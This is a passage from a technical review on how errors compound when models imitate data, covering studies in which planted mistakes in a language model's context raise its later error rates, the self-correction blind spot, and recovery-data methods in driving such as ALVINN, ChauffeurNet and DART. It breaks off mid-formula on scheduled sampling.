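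The last row of the table shows that ten correct statements in a row are enough to outweigh one error, so the error rate need not keep rising. Training on text by careful authors also helps. If only 1% of the authors were careless, the error rate would be 1.3% at the start and about 8% after one mistake. Both rates are lower than with a larger share of careless authors, but one mistake still multiplies the error rate by about six.

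### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues showed that real models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. They planted errors in a model's record of a running sum. The task needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its value and reports the new total.

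The researchers gave the planted answers the same format as the model's own and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was wrong. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from the length of the context. If accuracy drops further as the share of planted errors rises, the errors cause that further drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

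Both losses occurred, but only the first was smaller in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, yet their accuracy still fell steadily as the planted errors increased. This fits the example of the careless author, since a model that better captures patterns in its context should also do so when the pattern is one of mistakes.

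The Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the context. Alternatively, the models may have used the earlier answers less, because the program deleted their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to past totals. The experiment does not distinguish between the two. Prompting another family of models, Gemma 3, to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

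The effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could keep a simple counter going where models had failed to keep a running sum. The paper attributes the difference to the work in each turn, because the counter only goes up by one, while the sum requires a lookup and two-digit addition.

### Copying without inference

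A model could repeat its mistakes because it tends to copy text from its context, without any estimate of who is writing. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan gave each model a failed tool call followed by its error message, then measured how likely the model was to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

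Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. This version still produced 83% of the increase, so most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context rather than from the message that it had failed. Copying was weaker in the larger models, and all six models are far smaller than those behind current agents.

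*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in larger models. When an agent wrote a reply, the model's attention went disproportionately to the same positions in its earlier replies, so the fifth word of the new reply drew on words near the fifth of the old ones. The researchers suggest that the model treats its past replies as examples to imitate. Across eight simulated tasks, an agent built on Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 64.6 with its full history and 66.0 with the shorter one. As with the driving policies, more history made the results worse, although a shorter history also removes old feedback and leaves less text to process.

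Copying exact strings cannot fully explain the running-sum results, because each new wrong total is a new number. The models may have continued a looser pattern, in which totals do not follow from the listed values. This is close to inferring that the author is careless, and none of these experiments directly tests which of the two a model does.

### False statements that lead to others

The same mechanism can operate within a single answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. Shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore knew enough to avoid most of these claims, but made them to justify an answer they had already given. Imitating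 human text encourages this behaviour, because an explanation in such text usually supports the answer before it.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much one false claim raises the chance that the next is false. It used only answers that mixed true and false claims, to reduce the influence of topics on which a model gets everything wrong. A false claim multiplied that chance by 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model, and the factor grew with model size to 1.71.

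The paper's abstract states that bigger models are less reliable, but the paper's results do not support this as a general claim. From the smallest model to the largest, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying these figures by each model's factor gives the chance of a false claim after another false one, which fell from about 0.80 to about 0.50. The largest model is therefore more accurate in both situations. Its factor is higher because its error rate fell proportionally more after true claims than after false ones.

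To test whether the first error causes the later ones, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were generating answers. Wherever a model's predictions differed strongly from a stronger model's, a program lowered the probability of the tokens for which the difference was most unusual. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result shows that the later errors were avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that the first error caused them, because the program used the stronger model's probabilities and could also have prevented unrelated errors.

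### Conversations and agent runs

Experiments with planted errors show how much a bad history can hurt a model, but real histories contain fewer errors. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of real histories in 2,973 conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027. In a smaller sample, the gain was 0.069. It was nearly the same, 0.068, when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, so the harm came from the content of the replies rather than their length.

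A small average effect can hide large effects from a few replies. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it was given the full request in one message, then replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the outcome. Because they tried about six replacements per conversation, some of these improvements may be due to chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also reports that models often respond about as well when they see much less of the conversation.

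The effect can be larger when each turn builds on the last. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models were right about 60% of the time at the start of a dialogue but about 10% of the time after turn 20. Accuracy stayed high when the models received a verified summary of the current state instead of the dialogue. Because the summary also supplied correct information, this comparison does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the models' own errors.

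Mistakes in agent runs come in clusters. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a software agent's step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents that operate a computer's screen, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. One possible reason for the clusters is that a mistake in the agent's history misleads it. But some parts of a task are also harder than others, and a wrong command changes the files that the next command has to work with.

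Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of changing an agent's history while keeping the state of the environment the same. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task, restored the environment exactly, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points. When they rewrote the history to show the correct value, the new model got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% with the original history. When they left the error visible and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the model got 66% right, compared with 51% with a neutral note.

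Hiding an error in this experiment did not help, as it should have if errors in the history only encouraged more errors. The wrong value was still in the environment, and the model could use the record of it to see what needed fixing. The running sum had no such environment. For an agent, a visible mistake can therefore be both a bad example and useful information.

### What a person would do next

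A human driver steers an off-centre car back to the middle of its lane, whether wind, another driver or a computer put it off-centre. An engineer can therefore ask a driver for the right action in any position the learner reaches, even if the recordings lack it. This includes the case where a copycat car is still waiting at a green light.

Someone predicting how a flawed text will continue should expect more flaws, while a careful writer given the same text as a draft would correct it. In the example with two kinds of author, the error rate after one mistake is 23% for prediction and 1% for careful writing. Teacher forcing trains a model to predict, so training it on more text from the same mixture of authors would bring its error rate after one mistake closer to 23%.

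A different kind of data, such as drafts with an editor's corrections, can change this. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can also teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions, but the training signal has to compare the action the learner chose with the one the expert would have chosen at the same point. This requires the expert to respond to the learner's own text, and collections of finished human writing don't contain such responses.

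## Why human data contain few recoveries

Pomerleau's driver kept to the middle of the road, so the ALVINN recordings did not show how to return to it. Researchers make a similar complaint that people seldom demonstrate recovery from their own mistakes in text, so a model that imitates them has few examples to learn from. The claim that recoveries are rare is largely true of big deviations in driving and of finished writing, but less true of small steering corrections and of text in which one person corrects another, which are both common.

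### How often drivers recover

Drivers constantly make small corrections. *Evaluation of A Semi-Autonomous Lane Departure Correction System Using Naturalistic Driving Data* (2017) reports 529,096 lane departures by 118 drivers over four years, or about 4,500 per driver. Most presumably ended with the driver steering back.

Large recoveries are far rarer. The American study SHRP 2 recorded everyday trips with cameras and sensors in people's own cars. The *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trips. In a near-crash, someone had to make a sudden evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The study's *Overview* gives the total distance as about 35 million miles, so there was about one near-crash per 2,000 trips or 13,000 miles. If each manoeuvre lasted five seconds, they would fill less than four hours in total, in an archive of more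 than a million hours. The true number of near-crashes is probably somewhat higher, because reviewers checked only the moments that an algorithm had flagged.

At this rate, a 1,300-hour dataset, the size of nuPlan, would contain three or four near-crashes, and the 447,000 hours that Waymo used would contain about 1,200. A large fleet can therefore collect a useful number of recoveries, but they remain a tiny share of the data.

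Deviations between these extremes also quickly become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a driver's distance from the lane centre follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The car is then more than 30 cm off centre in 13% of video frames and more than 60 cm off in 0.27%. It is more than a metre off in about one frame in 1.7 million, or one frame in 19 hours at 25 frames a second. In practice, distraction and tiredness make large deviations more common than this.

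Recoveries are also unevenly spread across drivers. In a 12-month study by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, 7% of drivers had no crashes, near-crashes or lesser incidents, while the worst 7% had at least three crashes or minor collisions each. A company that hires careful drivers to record its training data therefore gets even fewer recoveries than average.

### Why a human recovery may not help the learner

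A near-crash often begins with another road user, such as a car that brakes suddenly. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) cites studies in which braking was the most common response. A policy that has drifted towards the verge needs to steer, so even many examples of hard braking may teach it little about how to recover.

Human and learned errors also lead to different states. A driver who looks away from the road drifts for a second or two, looks up and steers back. A policy that misreads a shadow may keep steering the wrong way for as long as the shadow is there. It can reach combinations of position, heading and speed that an inattentive driver seldom reaches, and by then the small corrections in the recordings may no longer be right.

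Even when human recordings include the off-centre states that a policy reaches, they contain the slip as well as the recovery. Suppose the car is 40 cm off centre and pointing outwards. In some recordings the driver has not noticed yet and holds the wheel still, while in others the driver is already steering back. The road looks the same in both cases, and the camera does not show where the driver is looking. A policy that predicts the average action therefore learns too weak a correction, and one that copies the whole recording also learns to drift.

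### Edited writing and filtered runs

Writers delete most of their mistakes before anyone else reads the text. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a finished report contains only the corrected figure. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. They used a language model to count the places where an author checked a result or abandoned a failing approach, and found that both were infrequent.

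The shortage of recoveries affected later training. Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked its work and backtracked, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either, reached 30%. Llama caught up with Qwen when, before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 8.3 million tokens of web pages that were rich in these behaviours and had been rewritten as worked solutions. Pages with few such behaviours, rewritten in the same way, helped little.

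Some kinds of text do preserve mistakes. In a debugging thread, someone posts broken code and someone else explains the fix, and in a tutoring dialogue a teacher corrects a pupil. But the person who corrects the mistake is usually not the one who made it. A model can learn from such exchanges how to respond to another speaker's error, which is different from stopping mid-paragraph to fix its own.

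Verbatim transcripts contain people correcting themselves, though often only slips of the tongue, and many transcribers remove these corrections. Revision histories contain an author's repairs, but usually as separate versions of a document. If a model is trained on one version at a time, its training text does not include the wrong sentence followed by its correction unless a developer joins the versions. The count by Gandhi and colleagues covers only mathematical pages, so it does not measure how common these sources are in training data as a whole.

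Models can correct themselves to a degree before any fine-tuning, so web text contains enough corrections to have some effect. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 partly trained versions of the open model OLMo 2 on six sets of problems. Each problem came with faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait". When the reasoning came from another source, the models solved at least one problem in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and problem set. When the reasoning was the model's own, they solved at least one problem in 154 combinations.

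These counts require only one solved problem, so they show that the ability exists but give little evidence of how reliable it is. The comparison also makes self-correction look harder than it is, because the self-correction test included only problems that every version of the same size had already got wrong.

Developers also select agent demonstrations, often keeping only the successful runs. A run that recovers fully counts as a success and stays in the data, so this filter cannot lower the share of runs with a successful recovery. Suppose an expert makes a mistake in 20 runs out of 100 and repairs it in 10 of those. The filter keeps the 80 clean runs and the 10 repaired ones, which raises the share from 10% to 11%. The filter does discard good repairs in runs that later fail for another reason. Recoveries become rare when the expert seldom makes mistakes, or when developers also prefer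 short and tidy runs.

### One error, two speakers

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or despite having that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by presenting the same error in two ways. In the internal condition, Tsui writes the error into the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In the external condition, the same words appear in the user's message, and the model starts a new reply. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it had the knowledge to correct both.

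The benchmark has three sets of questions. The first contains 286 trivial ones, such as what 1 + 1 is, with an obviously wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems, into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake each. The third has 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from solutions written by language models. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error) / (accuracy after an external error)

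Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer. The blind spot is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if the model corrects only the user's errors. If the model corrects neither kind of error, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 65.2% of the time after the user's error and 1.9% after its own, a blind spot of 97%.

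The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. It was smaller in two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%). The table gives the 14 models' average accuracy, including in a test where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the internal error.

| Questions | User's error | Model's own error | Own error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
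| Trivial | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The two conditions differ in more than who made the error. The model has to write something after a user's message, but it can stop after a finished answer of its own. In Tsui's example, a model starts its reply by saying that 1 + 1 is 3 and ends its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

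### What the average leaves out

The 64.5% comes entirely from errors that someone else wrote and placed in the model's reply. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves, but the formula does not work for these. They were collected because the model left them uncorrected, so its accuracy in the internal condition is zero by construction. Any model that corrected even one of them when a user presented it would therefore have a blind spot of 100%, and including such results would inflate the average.

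For these errors, Tsui instead reports the share that a model corrected when they appeared in the user's message, which ranged from 4.3% to 10.8% depending on the model and the test. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each test contained between 76 and 274 errors. Tsui treats these shares as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model may also have corrected some errors by solving the problem again and happening to get it right.

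As Tsui notes, the average therefore does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. The models left about nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected even when the errors appeared to be the user's. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct these errors, or the same faulty reasoning may have misled them again.

### Correction words in training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used after pretraining. As a rough measure of corrections, Tsui counted occurrences of seven markers in each training example: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".

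| Dataset | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes 2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback, Tulu 3 (each) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 | 326 |

The five datasets in the top row contain ordinary questions and answers, some written by people and some by models. Tsui argues that the synthetic ones inherit a preference for polished answers from the human examples and ratings behind them. The two datasets at the bottom contain reasoning traces from models, so most of the apparent corrections come from models. The counts exaggerate the contrast because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and the table does not adjust for length. Also, a word such as "But" does not always introduce a correction.

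A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the data matter. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on the mathematical tests even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so it probably learned to correct itself more generally. On the school problems, its accuracy after its own errors rose from 2% to 36%. Its accuracy after the user's errors fell from 65% to 56%, which also made the blind spot smaller.

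Correction words can become common without many actual corrections. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The count excludes any mistakes the models corrected before reaching a first answer.

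Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on traces with different amounts of this later checking. Training on traces with more checking raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The training data included only traces with correct answers, so it probably contained few real corrections.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gives an example of a model that learned to use backtracking phrases without getting better results. The base model used none in its solutions to coding problems. After 20 steps of fine-tuning on reasoning traces, it used them and its solutions were about 19 times as long, but its accuracy had dropped from 37.5% to 14.8%. Its accuracy recovered with further training.

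### The effect of "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after an internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, but on the school problems accuracy was about 60% with either word, compared with 80% with "Wait". Such words often come before a change of direction in pretraining text, so they make a correction more likely to follow.

Every question in this test contained an error, so a model that reversed its answer whenever it encountered "Wait" would score well, especially on trivial questions with only two possible answers. Elsewhere, it would change correct answers to wrong ones. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a similar drawback with different prompts. Opening words such as "Okay" led models to backtrack more, which improved their results on arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base but worsened them on simple factual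 questions. Without these supplied openings, the models often used the wrong approach for the question.

### Reasoning models and later work

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning had small or even negative blind spots, where a negative one means that the model corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's. The same was true of models trained only to imitate a reasoning model's traces. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on such traces, had blind spots of 11%, −3% and −5% on the three sets of questions. Reinforcement learning may have produced the corrections originally, but another model can learn to make them by imitation.

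The Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because the same network can answer with or without reasoning first. After an internal error, Qwen3-14B was right 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" to the version without reasoning raised its accuracy to 87%.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the speaker's role matters apart from the position in the conversation. They planted a wrong claim in an agent's reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory, and asked the agent to check its work. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these labels significantly raised the share of runs in which the agent named and rejected the claim. The largest increase in each of the ten was between 23 and 93 percentage points.

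Repetition alone does not explain the effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside one model's reasoning, the share rose by 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory label. General warnings did not work either. Telling the same model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the share from 17% to 3%.

Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the claim without being asked. Chen and colleagues also counted only explicit corrections. The agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the new labels had little effect on final accuracy. Some apparent failures to correct an error are therefore failures to report it, which still matters to anyone who relies on the written reasoning.

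### A missing ability or a missing trigger

The evidence suggests that models already have the ability to recover from planted errors, but that it isn't triggered. Adding one word had about the same effect on Qwen3-14B as a period of reasoning, and that word could not have taught the model any new arithmetic.

Experiments on the models' internal activity support this explanation. Tsui calculated the average difference in activity between internal and external errors, then subtracted a multiple of it while Llama-3.1-8B was processing an internal error. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly changed activity in this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a pattern of activity found in a base model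 triggered backtracking in its fine-tuned counterpart, which suggests that fine-tuning built on something already in the base model.

The case is much weaker for models' own errors. Tsui's lower bound shows an untriggered ability to self-correct for roughly one error in ten at most, and the rest may well involve missing knowledge. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. As models improve, rechecking may fix a smaller share of their remaining mistakes, and a failing test or an error message would help more than a reminder to check.

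Human text contains few self-corrections but many cases of people correcting one another, and a language model can learn to recognise errors from these. The scarcity of self-correction therefore better explains why a model lacks the habit of correcting itself than why it would lack the skill. Driving logs seldom show one driver correcting another's steering, so a driving policy may lack the skill as well as the habit, in which case a trigger would not help.

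## Adding artificial mistakes to the training data

When recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes, developers can create them by altering a recorded example so that something has gone wrong and pairing it with the action that would correct it. Engineers have done this for driving since about 1990, because simple geometry gives the right steering for a car that is off course. Text has no such formula, so attempts to use the same idea for text have had to get the corrections in other ways.

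### Why ALVINN's driver did not swerve

The first ALVINN networks learned from 1,200 artificial road images, which took about six hours to generate. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that a network trained this way steered the van along a 400-metre path. However, such networks often drove poorly where real roads differed from the artificial ones, for example on sharper curves, and multi-lane roads would have needed a far more complex image generator. Pomerleau therefore switched to recording a human driver, but the driver steered carefully, so the recordings contained no examples of recovering from mistakes.

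One way to get examples of recovery was for the driver to swerve on purpose and then steer back. Pomerleau rejected this because someone would have had to switch learning off whenever the van left the centre of the road and on again when it turned back. Otherwise the network would have learned to swerve off the road as well as to return. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different situations, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

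### Shifted images and computed steering

Pomerleau instead altered the images in software. A program made 14 variants of each camera image, showing the road as if the van were up to 60 centimetres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees away from its true heading. Assuming that the ground was flat, the program worked out which spot on the ground each pixel of the new image would show and copied that spot from the original image. An earlier version, which Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, only shifted the images sideways, in steps of 25 centimetres.

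Each variant also needed a new steering direction. Pomerleau used a rule called *pure pursuit*, which steers towards a point on the road some distance ahead. The program first worked out where the driver's own steering would take the van in the next two to three seconds and assumed that this point was in the centre of the road. It then calculated the arc that would take the shifted van to the same point:

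r = (l² + d²) / 2d

Here r is the radius of the arc, l is the look-ahead distance, and d is how far to the side of the target the van would end up if it drove straight on. If the road is straight and the van is shifted by s and turned outwards by an angle θ, then d = cos θ · (s + l tan θ).

For example, a van that is half a metre off centre, parallel to the road and aiming for a point 30 metres ahead should steer along a very gentle arc with a radius of 900 metres. If it also points 2 degrees outwards, the radius falls to about 290 metres. The rule roughly matches what people do. In a study that Pomerleau cites, drivers who were 1 metre off course at 50 kilometres per hour steered back along arcs with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres, and pure pursuit gave a radius of 594 metres.

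The calculation does not depend on what the road looks like, so the same program worked for dirt tracks and highways. Nobody had to drive badly on purpose. The driver occasionally steered the wrong way through inattention, and the network trained on these mistakes too. In one version, Pomerleau had the program discard some stored examples at random so that such mistakes would eventually drop out of the training set.

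### The smears in the altered images

A shifted image has a blank area along one edge, where the new view includes ground that the camera did not see. The first version of the program filled each blank pixel with the nearest visible piece of ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear depended on how far the program had shifted the image, so the network learned to use it to predict the correct steering direction. The network drove poorly on the road because real camera images had no smears.

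Road edges and lane markings usually run parallel to the direction of travel, so Pomerleau changed the program to extend them that way. The average steering error on 100 real test images fell from 3.5 to 2.2 output units, out of the network's 30. The misleading clue resembles the brake light on the dashboard, except that Pomerleau had introduced this one himself while trying to teach recovery.

Pomerleau also compared three networks on a 100-metre stretch of bicycle path. All three had trained on the same number of images.

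| Training images | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side of the path | – |
| Camera images and shifted variants | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| The same, with a balanced store of 200 earlier examples | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The first network failed partly because it could not recover from mistakes and partly because its training had ended on a long right turn, which biased it towards steering right. The shifted images added both recoveries and variety to the training set, so the test does not separate their effects. In another test on the same path, which Pomerleau reports in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, the van's position had a standard deviation of 7.2 centimetres under the network's control and 5.5 centimetres with a person at the wheel.

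### Cameras to the left and right

Extra cameras can supply real off-centre images in place of computed ones. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a system from the chip maker NVIDIA that recorded with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed roughly what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further to that side. The researchers paired these images with steering that would bring the car back to its proper position and heading within two seconds. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the team first used such a set of cameras to train a network to identify which of the three had taken a picture.

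Two side cameras provide only two offsets, so Bojarski and colleagues generated the views from positions in between, and all the rotated views, from the nearest camera's image. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees, but they report that the distortions caused no great problem in training. They drew the shifts and rotations from a bell curve twice as wide as the one they measured for human drivers, so that the training data would include larger deviations than people normally make.

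Trained on about 72 hours of recordings, the network steered for approximately 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted six seconds for each human intervention. If interventions on the road also took six seconds, 98% would correspond to one every five minutes. They say that the car would slowly drift off the road without the extra images, but they do not report a comparison with a network trained without them.

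### ChauffeurNet's altered paths

Waymo researchers made such a comparison in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). They trained a network on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, showing the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, and its output was the path the car should follow. A program can move a car in such a drawing without smearing the image.

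To create examples of recovery, the researchers moved the car's current position by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position, keeping the original start and end points. The part of the path leading away from the original route appeared only in the car's past positions, and the network had to predict the part leading back. The altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to drive this way habitually.

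Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose and added penalties for predicting a path that overlapped with another object or left the road. On ordinary recordings, the network rarely incurs such penalties once it has learned to stay close to the expert, because the expert never crashes. But the imitation loss still rewarded the network for following the altered path, even into a parked car. To weaken that loss, they tried halving its weight throughout and, separately, switching it off for a random half of the examples, a method called *imitation dropout*.

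They tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Returning to the lane | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never recovered | Hit the car about half the time, and sometimes got stuck behind it |
| With altered paths | Recovered at lower speeds | Hit the car about half the time |
| With added penalties as well | Recovered at lower speeds | Hit the car about half the time |
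| With the imitation loss halved as well | Always recovered | Hit the car about half the time |
| With imitation dropout instead | Always recovered | Hit the car 10% of the time |

The lane test shows that altered examples can teach a recovery that 60 days of ordinary driving did not. But the car started from offsets and heading errors like those in the altered examples, so the test does not show how well the network recovered from deviations it had caused itself. In the parked-car test, adding the altered paths alone made little difference, which shows that recovery is only part of the problem. When a slower car was ahead, the network trained with imitation dropout sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and touched the edge of the road.

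Plain behaviour cloning predicted the expert's path in unaltered recordings more accurately than the final model did, even though the final model drove much better. This is expected because the extra training was for situations that those recordings don't contain. The final model also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

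### Noise while the expert drives

Altered images and paths require a formula for the correction. In another method, the expert supplies it. A person steers while a program adds a small random amount to each steering command, and the car follows the sum. The recording keeps only the person's command, so the program's mistakes never become examples to copy. This avoids the need to switch learning on and off, which was one of Pomerleau's objections to swerving, but it is still dangerous in traffic.

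The noise has to be of the right kind. If it is too weak, the expert rarely has anything to correct, and if it is too strong, the recordings show situations the learner will never reach. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit the noise to the learner's own errors. They record a few demonstrations, train a learner, and compare its actions with the expert's in the recorded states:

Σ = average of (learner's action − expert's action)(learner's action − expert's action)ᵀ

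The covariance matrix Σ describes how large the errors are in each component of the action and which errors tend to occur together. If a learner's steering is inaccurate but its braking is nearly perfect, most of the noise goes into the steering. The researchers then scale Σ to match the total error they expect from the finished policy, and record more demonstrations with this noise.

In one test, four people taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle of mustard in a cluttered cupboard. Each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more with each method. Policies trained with the fitted noise succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary behaviour cloning. Doubling the target level of noise lowered the success rate to 72%, possibly because it made the task too hard for the demonstrators.

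On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger, which has the expert label states that the learner reaches. The robot also performed better during data collection with DART, which matters because very poor runs could damage a real robot. For a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while DAgger's runs earned over 80% less than the expert's.

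Laskey and colleagues found that plain noise, the same in every direction, did badly. Zhang and colleagues later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that plain noise is enough to prevent exponential growth of errors, even in systems that are unstable without control, if half the runs have noise and half do not:

Error in use ≤ C · (T/σ²) · error on the mixed demonstrations

Here σ is the size of the noise and C is a constant of the system. The expert must keep the system stable, the system and the policies must be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Without noise, the error in such systems can grow as fast as 2ᵀ.

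Plain noise works because, like the learner's errors, it enters the system through the actions. The system amplifies both in the same directions, so the noisy runs provide the most examples of recovery where errors would grow fastest. In directions where errors die out by themselves, the noise has little effect, but the learner also has little to learn. In the earlier lane example, a recording made at the exact centre could not show whether the driver steers towards the centre or away from it, but a few small random pushes would show which.

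Differences in noise strength may explain why the two studies disagree. Laskey and colleagues gave the plain noise a standard deviation of 1 in each component of the action. Zhang and colleagues describe noise of about 0.4 per component as already sizable, since the actions in their running task range from −1 to 1. They also mixed in clean runs. With noisy runs alone, the learner sees too little of the path the expert would normally follow, and the theory predicts an error that no amount of data would remove.

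In one set of experiments, one round of noisy recording performed as well as DAgger and DART, which collect data in several rounds. Labeling the recordings with the disturbed actions instead of the expert's intended ones led to catastrophic results.

### Scheduled sampling

The earliest well-known counterpart for text is *scheduled sampling*, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in the 2015 paper that described the mismatch between training and use. At each position in a training text, the model receives at random either the true previous token or one sampled from its own predictions. At first it nearly always receives the true token, and the share of its own tokens rises as training proceeds. This trains the model to continue from its own mistakes.

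However, the model still has to predict the next token in the original text. Suppose half the training texts say "New York" and half say "Los Angeles". In a text that says "Los Angeles", the program may replace "Los" with the model's own guess, "New". The model then has to predict "Angeles" after "New".

Let q be the probability of keeping the true token, and suppose that the model has learned to start with "New" half the time. The best prediction under scheduled sampling is then:

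P("York" after "New") = q + (1 − q)/2

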